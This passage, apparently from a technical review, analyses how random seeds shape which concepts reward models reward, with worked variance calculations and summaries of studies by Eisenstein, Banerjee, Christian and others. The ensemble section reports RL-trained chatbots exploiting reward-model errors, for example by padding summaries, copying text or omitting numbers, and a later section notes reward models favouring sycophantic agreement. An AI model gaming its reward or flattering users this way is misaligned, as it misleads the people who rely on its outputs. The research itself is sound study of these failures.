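To separate the effects of the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed, a study needs several base models that differ only in their pretraining seed, and several reward models fine-tuned from each with different seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues used this design in their 25-model experiment. Such a study keeps the architecture, the source of the pretraining text, the preference pairs and the length of training fixed.

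Every reward model then scores the same test pairs. The two responses in a pair answer the same prompt and differ, as far as possible, in one concept. For each reward model and each concept, the researcher calculates

effect = average of [r(x, response with the concept) − r(x, response without it)] / S.

S is the standard deviation of that model's score differences between ordinary responses to the same prompt. The subtraction removes the free constant C(x), and dividing by S puts the models on a common scale. An effect of −0.5 means the concept lowers the score by half the typical difference between two responses.

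The test pairs also add noise. If the scaled change varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 1, the average over 400 pairs has a standard error of 0.05. A difference of that size between two models may come from the choice of prompts, so it helps to repeat the calculation on random subsets of the pairs.

Researchers should also leave the reward model in which they discovered a concept out of the count, or choose their concepts before seeing any results. A search picks out concepts whose effects look large, partly because chance has exaggerated some of them. Those effects will tend to be smaller in every other model, even if the seed makes no difference.

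### An invented example with six reward models

The numbers in this example are invented. A team pretrains three base models and fine-tunes each one twice, which gives six reward models. It measures the effects of hedging and of adding headings.

| Pretraining seed | Hedging, run 1 | Hedging, run 2 | Headings, run 1 | Headings, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.60 | −0.50 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 2 | −0.20 | −0.30 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
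| 3 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.10 | −0.30 |

Hedging lowers the score in all six models, by 0.40 on average. Headings raise the score in three models and lower it in the other three, and these effects average to zero.

The team can now estimate how much of the variation comes from each kind of seed. For hedging, they first assume that each of the six runs used its own fine-tuning seed.

1. **Variance within base models.** The variance of two numbers is half their squared difference. For hedging this gives 0.10² / 2 = 0.005 for the first base model, 0.005 for the second and 0 for the third. The average, 0.0033, estimates the variance due to the fine-tuning seed.
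2. **Variance between base models.** The averages for the three base models are −0.55, −0.25 and −0.40, and their variance is (0.15² + 0.15² + 0²) / 2 = 0.0225.
3. **Correction.** Each of these averages comes from only two runs, so it still contains half of the fine-tuning variance, or 0.0017. Subtracting this leaves 0.0208 for the pretraining seed.
4. **Share.** The pretraining seed accounts for 0.0208 / (0.0208 + 0.0033), or about 86% of the variance.

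For headings, the two runs on each base model differ by 0.40, so the variance within base models is 0.40² / 2 = 0.08. The averages for the base models are 0.10, 0 and −0.10, with a variance of 0.01. Each average covers two runs, so the correction subtracts half of 0.08, which gives 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. A true variance can't be negative, so the estimate is zero, and the team has detected no effect of the pretraining seed.

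The 86% for hedging means that results from a single base model can be misleading. If the team had used only the first base model, it would have measured effects of −0.60 and −0.50 and might have concluded that the true effect is close to −0.55. More fine-tuning runs on that base model would have made the estimate look more precise without revealing that the effect is about half as large with the second pretraining seed. The effect of hedging keeps its sign across seeds, but its size is much less stable.

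A high share alone does not mean that a concept is unstable. If all the hedging effects had lain between −0.41 and −0.39, the pretraining seed could still have accounted for 86% of a negligible variance. The team should therefore report the sizes of the effects alongside the shares.

### How little six runs can establish

The 86% estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only six models. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the pretraining share runs from 0% to over 99%. For headings, the interval runs from 0% to about 81%, so the pretraining seed could still matter a great deal.

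The average effect of hedging is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to −0.03. This interval is calculated from the averages for the three base models, because models with the same base tend to agree. Treating all six results as independent would give an interval from −0.55 to −0.25, which is much too narrow.

The same problem affects the count of signs. Six independent coin tosses would all land the same way about 3% of the time. But if the sign depended only on the base model, there would be only three independent tosses, which would all land the same way 25% of the time.

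The main remedy is to use more pretraining seeds. With five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning runs on each, an estimated share of 86% would have an interval from about 62% to 98%, which is enough to conclude that the pretraining seed matters more than the fine-tuning seed. This design requires 25 reward models and five base models, and the base models take more compute to train.

Reusing the same fine-tuning seeds with every base model gives more information for the same compute. Suppose the first runs in the table all used one fine-tuning seed and the second runs all used another. The effect of headings is then exactly 0.40 lower with the second seed in every base model, which suggests that something about that seed, such as the order of the preference pairs, causes the drop.

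This layout needs a different calculation because the fine-tuning seed now has an effect common to all three base models. For headings, the fine-tuning seed accounts for 89% of the variance and the pretraining seed for 11%. For hedging, the pretraining seed's share falls slightly, to 80%, and the other 20% comes from particular combinations of the two seeds. A study should therefore state whether it reused its fine-tuning seeds, since that changes the conclusion about headings one would draw from the same six numbers.

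## Which concepts hold across seeds and which vary

No published study seems to have retrained a reward model with several seeds and checked whether each concept's effect on the score recurred. The closest experiments retrained reward models but compared their scores, their choices of response and the chatbots trained with them instead of concepts. Other studies measured concepts across many public reward models, which differ in their base models and preference data as well as their seeds.

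Those public models still provide some evidence about seeds, because each came from its own training run. If ten different reward models all score hedged answers lower, the effect appeared in ten fine-tuning runs despite the models' other differences, which is evidence that the concept is stable across seeds. Disagreement between the models is almost no evidence about the seed, because the data or the base model could also have caused it. Reward models built on the same base model share its pretraining seed, so they count as one model when judging stability across pretraining seeds.

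### Equal accuracy, different choices

Eisenstein and colleagues came closest to answering this question in 2023, when they trained 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, holding a helpful dialogue and summarising news articles accurately. In every combination, the standard deviation of accuracy among the 25 models was at most 1.2 percentage points.

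The team then drew 16 responses to each prompt and had every reward model choose the best one. The table shows how often two models made the same choice. Models with the same pretraining seed differ only in their fine-tuning seed.

| Task | Model size | Same choice, same pretraining seed (%) | Same choice, different pretraining seeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | 69.5 | 44.7 |
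| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 65.1 | 39.4 |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 56.7 | 40.0 |
| Dialogue | 220 million | 62.0 | 40.6 |
| Dialogue | 770 million | 57.9 | 41.3 |
| Dialogue | 3 billion | 54.7 | 43.6 |

Two models choosing at random would agree 6.25% of the time. Models with different pretraining seeds agreed much more often than that, but they disagreed more than half the time on both tasks and at every size. Changing only the fine-tuning seed changed between 30% and 45% of the choices. The pretraining seed added less disagreement in larger models. On dialogue, it lowered agreement by 21 points in the smallest models and by 11 points in the largest. Three sizes are too few to say whether this trend continues in models with tens of billions of parameters.

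These figures make the models look more different than they are, because the best few of 16 responses often have nearly equal scores. With only two responses to choose from, the 3-billion-parameter summary models agreed 85.9% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 78.1% if they didn't. If the score gaps of two models follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the chance that both prefer the same response is

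1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

Solving for ρ, the correlation between two reward models' scores, gives 0.90 when the models share a pretraining seed and 0.77 when they don't. Two models that correlate at 0.77 can therefore still give their top scores to different responses in 60% of sets of 16.

These correlations also give a rough estimate of how much depends on each seed. Suppose a model's score gap is the sum of a part common to all the models, a part due to the pretraining seed and a part due to the fine-tuning seed. The correlation between two models is then the share of the variance they have in common. On summaries, 77% of the variance is common to all the models, 13% comes from the pretraining seed and 10% from the fine-tuning seed. For dialogue, the shares are 83%, 7% and 10%.

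A concept that raised the score with some seeds and lowered it equally with others would add nothing to the part of the score that is common across seeds. The concepts that contribute most to score differences between ordinary responses therefore probably keep their sign when both seeds change. This argument doesn't cover rare properties, such as three spaces between words, because they contribute almost nothing to the variance on ordinary responses. Their effects could reverse without noticeably lowering the correlation between seeds.

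The seed matters more when outputs are selected for high scores. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 for a random summary to 2.88 for the chosen one. Other models with the same pretraining seed gave the chosen summaries an average of 2.63, and models with different pretraining seeds gave them 2.35. About a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared when a model with a different pretraining seed did the scoring. Disagreement between models also grew during reinforcement learning, most when the penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour was weak.

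Overall accuracy can thus stay the same while individual judgements change. SAEs show a similar pattern. When Peng and colleagues retrained one SAE with a second seed, the share of its features with a match in every larger SAE went from 72.6% to 72.7%, although some of the individual features changed.

### Habits that several reward models taught their chatbots

Averaging the scores of several reward models cancels some of their seed-dependent errors but leaves the errors they all share. Eisenstein and colleagues averaged ensembles of five models that differed in either their fine-tuning seed or their pretraining seed. In one experiment, they trained chatbots against the smallest reward models with a weak penalty, then scored the results with a much larger reward model. The average score was −0.35 with single reward models, 0.04 with ensembles that varied the fine-tuning seed and 1.22 with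 ensembles that varied the pretraining seed. Much of what the chatbots exploited must therefore have depended on the pretraining seed.

Averaging the reward models left some errors in place. The team trained one chatbot against an ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining seeds, and one against each member of the ensemble. They then looked for ways in which the trained chatbots differed sharply from both their earlier versions and the preference data, and found five.

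- On Reddit posts, summaries grew longer with every member. With the ensemble, their length doubled.
- Those summaries also copied more from the post. With the ensemble, the overlap doubled.
- On news articles, where the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter with every member.
- The news summaries also left out numbers more often with every member.
- In dialogue, the share of answers containing a list rose to about 50% with the ensemble and with three of its five members.

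These habits are the closest thing to seed-stable concepts found so far in retrained reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues say all the members agree that the habits improve responses, but this is too strong for lists, since two of the five members did not lead to a similar rise in lists. Those two reward models may reward lists less, or their chatbots may have written too few lists early in training for the reward to reinforce them. Having all five reward models score the same answers with and without list formatting would distinguish these explanations.

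Length and lists also differ in how much support they had in the preference data. Preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, so the data gave every reward model some training signal in favor of length. Lists appeared in about 8% of both preferred and rejected dialogue responses, so the data did not favor them. This fits the expectation that concepts with support in the data reappear more reliably after retraining. But the evidence is weak, because the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 48% to 100% for a concept found in five of five members, and 15% to 95% for one found in three of five.

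The news summaries show that a behavior can recur with every seed without reflecting a preference that people expressed. The reward came from a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every model learned the same simple strategy of writing less. A short summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong, regardless of the seed.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from the chatbots' writing, not the reward models' scores. Summaries may have grown longer because the reward models give higher scores for coverage, and covering more of a post takes more words. The team did not score contrast pairs that differ only in length.

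Another team could do this with fairly little compute, because Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their base models, as the earlier MultiBERTs project did for the language model BERT. The team would only have to fine-tune the reward models, 25 for each task and size, and could then measure the effects of length, lists and hedging with the calculation described for a retraining study. T5 models of this size are old and small by the standards of 2026, so the results might not hold for current reward models, but they would be the first direct measurements.

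### Fine-tuning seeds on a fixed base model

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, compared ten reward models that share everything except the final score layer. They first trained an ordinary reward model from Gemma-2B-IT, a small chatbot from Google, on about 50,000 preference pairs. Then they attached nine more score layers, froze the rest of the network and continued training all ten layers on the same data. Each layer has 2,048 weights, so this stage trained only 20,480 weights in total.

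All ten models take the same activations as input, so each concept is present to the same degree in all of them. A probe for hedging, for example, would give identical results on all ten. The models can differ only in how they use a concept, which for hedging depends on how each model's reward direction lines up with the hedging direction.

The ten models gave very different scores to the same response, such as a correct answer about who created Superman. For preferred responses in four parts of the RewardBench benchmark, the variance of the ten scores ranged from about 3 to 14.

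The free constant in the Bradley-Terry loss can inflate these variances. Suppose one model scores two responses to a prompt at 5 and 4, and another scores them at 1 and 0. The variance of their scores for the better response is 4²/2 = 8, yet the models agree completely about the gap. The same thing can happen with a shared network, because the final hidden states h_A and h_B of two responses to one prompt tend to have much in common. Each score includes that common part, but it cancels in the difference:

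rᵢ(x, A) − rᵢ(x, B) = wᵢ · (h_A − h_B).

Banerjee and colleagues also measured the variance across models of the score gap between preferred and rejected responses. They describe it as substantial and conclude that the models differ by more than a constant. That conclusion is sound, since the variance would be zero if the models differed only by a constant. The variances of 3 to 14 for the scores themselves include the constant, so they are still a poor guide to how much the models disagree about preferences.

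The remaining disagreement may come more from short training than from differences in what the seeds lead a model to learn. The ten layers trained for 2,060 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001 that shrank over time. With the kind of optimiser the team used, these settings typically let a weight move by about 0.01 in total. Layers of this size commonly start, by default, with random weights of about 0.01 to 0.02, so the final weights may consist largely of those random values. The original layer had also been through the first stage of training, so the ten did not start on equal terms. Measuring the variance of the score gaps before and after the second stage would show how much of that variance the training removed.

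This experiment changes less than a normal fine-tuning seed does, since all ten models share the layers below the score. It also doesn't measure individual concepts, though it could easily be extended to do so. For example, a researcher could measure the effect of hedging on each model's score by calculating wᵢ · (m₊ − m₋), where wᵢ is the model's reward direction and m₊ and m₋ are the average final hidden states of texts with and without hedging.

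*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) fine-tuned image models on photographs of birds, matched individual concepts between them, and measured how similar the concepts were. Two models that started from the same pretrained network but used different fine-tuning seeds had an average similarity of about 0.89, compared with about 0.80 for two models with different pretraining methods. The seed changed the concepts, but less than the pretraining method did. This is at most a hint about reward models, because the comparison used only two fine-tuning seeds, and a new pretraining method is a bigger change than a new pretraining seed.

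### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Values such as freedom or love are hard to test with contrast pairs, because rewriting an answer to express a different value usually changes its content too. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, instead gave ten public reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each one score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Models based on Gemma have about 256,000 tokens, and those based on Llama 3 have about 128,000. This method, called exhaustive token search, ranks all one-token answers without sampling.

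Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. The Gemma-based model put forms of "love" at or near the top, along with "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based model put "freedom" first and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. At the bottom, the Gemma-based model had slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model had mostly fragments of computer code.

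The team calculated the rank correlation between every pair of models' rankings and tried to predict it from what the two models had in common. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a later study by the same group, reports that base model choice can explain 27% of the variance in ranking differences.

That figure comes from considering the base model alone. When the original analysis added developer, parameter count and RewardBench leaderboard position, position explained nearly everything and the base model was no longer significant at the 5% level. The best-fitting version kept position and base model, with coefficients of 0.69 and 0.05 respectively. Christian and colleagues interpret this as a separate effect of the base model.

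The data can't really separate leaderboard rank from base model. The models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th were all based on Gemma, and the six ranked from 10th to 20th were all based on Llama. Only the Gemma-based model in 31st place broke the pattern, so models close on the leaderboard nearly always had the same kind of base. The p-values are also too low because the 45 pairs come from only ten models. Each model appears in nine pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

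The 27% also has a limit as evidence about seeds. Each of the ten reward models was trained only once, and the remaining 73% includes differences in data, size and training recipe as well as seeds, so we can't tell how much of it is due to chance.

Agreement among the ten reward models is more useful. The models tended to give higher scores to common words. When the prompt asked for the best thing ever, this effect was statistically significant in all ten. But positive words are common in English, and after the team controlled for how positive each word is, it remained significant in only two. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, the effect was significant in seven models before this correction and eight after. A weak preference for common words seems to recur across many training runs, at least for some prompts. The reward models may have inherited it from their base models, which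 learn to predict common words more often.

### Agency and communion

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* tests the contrast between freedom and love more systematically, using lists of words that psychologists have sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "ability", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "friendship" and "family", concern relationships. The study tested ten leading reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, on 54 versions of the question. Half the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

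When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, which makes it less likely that the models simply rank certain words higher whatever the question. The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43, or about four-tenths of a standard deviation. If the values were normally distributed, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

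The labels "agency" and "communion" describe the two model families only relative to each other. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words, averaging 3.7 and 2.3 respectively.

The study found the same contrast in the language models underlying these reward models. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed it in the probabilities they assigned to the words, both before and after instruction tuning, so the difference existed before reward model training.

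To compare more language models, the study adapted the idea of an implicit reward. If one model gives a token the probability p and another gives it q, the logarithm of q/p shows which of them favours the token. But this ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever write, so the study multiplies it by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p).

A token that goes from a probability of 0.1 to 0.5 scores 0.3 × 1.61 = 0.48. One that goes from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹ has a much larger ratio but scores almost zero. As a check, the team trained Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and those words were the ten highest-scoring tokens.

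In the comparison from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" was the highest-scoring token and "Love" was the lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of three Gemma models with seven Llama models.

This matters for seeds because models of different sizes come from different pretraining runs. If chance alone decided how far each of the ten models leaned from love towards freedom, all seven Llama models would lean further towards freedom than all three Gemma models in only about 1 case in 120. The true probability is higher, because some models in a family share a pretraining run and developers often train small models partly on the outputs of larger ones. Even so, a difference between the families explains the pattern better than chance variation between seeds does. The study similarly argues that its results go beyond preferences that might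 vary with the random seed, but it did not repeat any pretraining run with a new seed.

### How preference training changes the gap

The same study also trained its own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings for both. It saved each model and scored the whole vocabulary every 1,000 steps. On about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 steps, and then stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578.

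The words whose scores changed most were those the two models had scored differently. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered those for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model did the opposite, raising its score for "families" and lowering its score for "accuracy". Both models were learning from the same preferences, which made their scores more similar.

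More preference data narrowed the gap further. The team trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, and concluded that roughly 100,000 pairs are needed to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. However, a Qwen-based reward model leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the Llama-based model persisted at the largest amount of data. Two public reward models based on Llama and Gemma also still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its values.

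The team used fixed seeds in all its own runs, which makes them reproducible but means that each combination of base model and dataset produced only one reward model. A gap between one Llama run and one Gemma run could therefore partly reflect the fine-tuning seed. The seed is unlikely to explain the direction of the gap, which was the same with two datasets, with several amounts of data, and in public models from other developers.

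The narrowing near 100,000 pairs is less certain, because the evidence comes mainly from one run per base model. If the gap typically varies by a few hundred places in the ranking from seed to seed, a single pair of runs could show a small gap by chance. Training five models per base on 100,000 pairs would show whether the average gap had shrunk.

Runs with more data also trained for longer. Every run went through its data twice in batches of 16, so the smallest took about 1,600 steps and the largest about 13,000. In the Skywork runs, the gap stopped narrowing long before training ended, which suggests that extra steps alone do not close it.

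Language models seem to behave similarly. In concurrent work that the study cites, Murthy and colleagues examined how language models trade one value off against another during RLHF. The choice of base model had a lasting effect, and the gaps between models were largest at the start of RLHF and narrowed but did not close.

### Hedging, agreement and length in public models

Hedging has the most consistent results of any concept tested in current reward models. All five models in *One Bias After Another* penalised it, but two of them share a Llama base, so they represent only four base models. If the sign of the effect were a coin toss for each base model, all four would agree 12.5% of the time, so the result is evidence for a stable sign but doesn't establish one. The analyses of preference datasets also found that people often prefer answers without expressions of uncertainty, which is an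 independent reason to expect the penalty to recur.

The penalty was much smaller in the DeBERTa-based model than in the other four, but that model is older and was trained differently, so the difference may not be due to the seed.

All five models also favoured some wrong answers that the user had suggested. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of human preferences. It also cites a study in which fine-tuning five language models on warm, friendly conversations, without any preference training, increased agreement with users' false beliefs by about 40%. A reward model could therefore learn this habit from its preference pairs or inherit it from a chatbot it was built on. An inherited habit would probably remain after retraining with a new fine-tuning seed. No experiment discussed here varied only the seed and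 measured sycophancy.

Length has the clearest source in the data. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, longer responses are systematically more common among those that people chose. Yet public reward models score length differently, and even one model's apparent preference depends on the test. Removing the length direction from the Allen Institute's model reduced its penalty for long mathematics solutions but strengthened its preference for longer responses on a general benchmark, where the rank correlation between length and score rose from 0.37 to 0.44. A study of seeds would have to test every model on the same texts, because differences between tests could otherwise look like differences between reward models.

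### The evidence by concept

The table shows how strong the evidence is that each concept would keep its effect if only the seed changed. Strong evidence would require several seeds of each kind and a direct measurement of the concept's effect on the score, and no concept has both.

| Concept | What varied | What held | Evidence of seed stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, in Reddit summaries | Pretraining seed of five T5 reward models | Chatbots wrote longer summaries with all five | Moderate for the direction, though indirect, because it comes from chatbots' behaviour |
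| Length, in public reward models | Base model, data, recipe and seed together | No common direction across models and tests | None either way |
| List format | Pretraining seed of five T5 reward models | Lists rose to about half of answers with three of the five | Weak, with some sign that the effect varies |
| Hedging | Base model, data, recipe and seed together, in five public models | All five penalised it, by different amounts | Moderate for the sign, none for the size |
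| Sycophancy | Base model, data, recipe and seed together, in five public models | All five favoured some wrong suggestions | Weak, because the amount varied widely and no test isolated the seed |
| Agency and communion words | Base model, data, recipe and seed together in ten public models; base model and data in controlled runs with fixed seeds | Llama-based models leaned towards agency compared with Gemma-based ones | Moderate for the direction of the difference between families, weak for its narrowing near 100,000 pairs |
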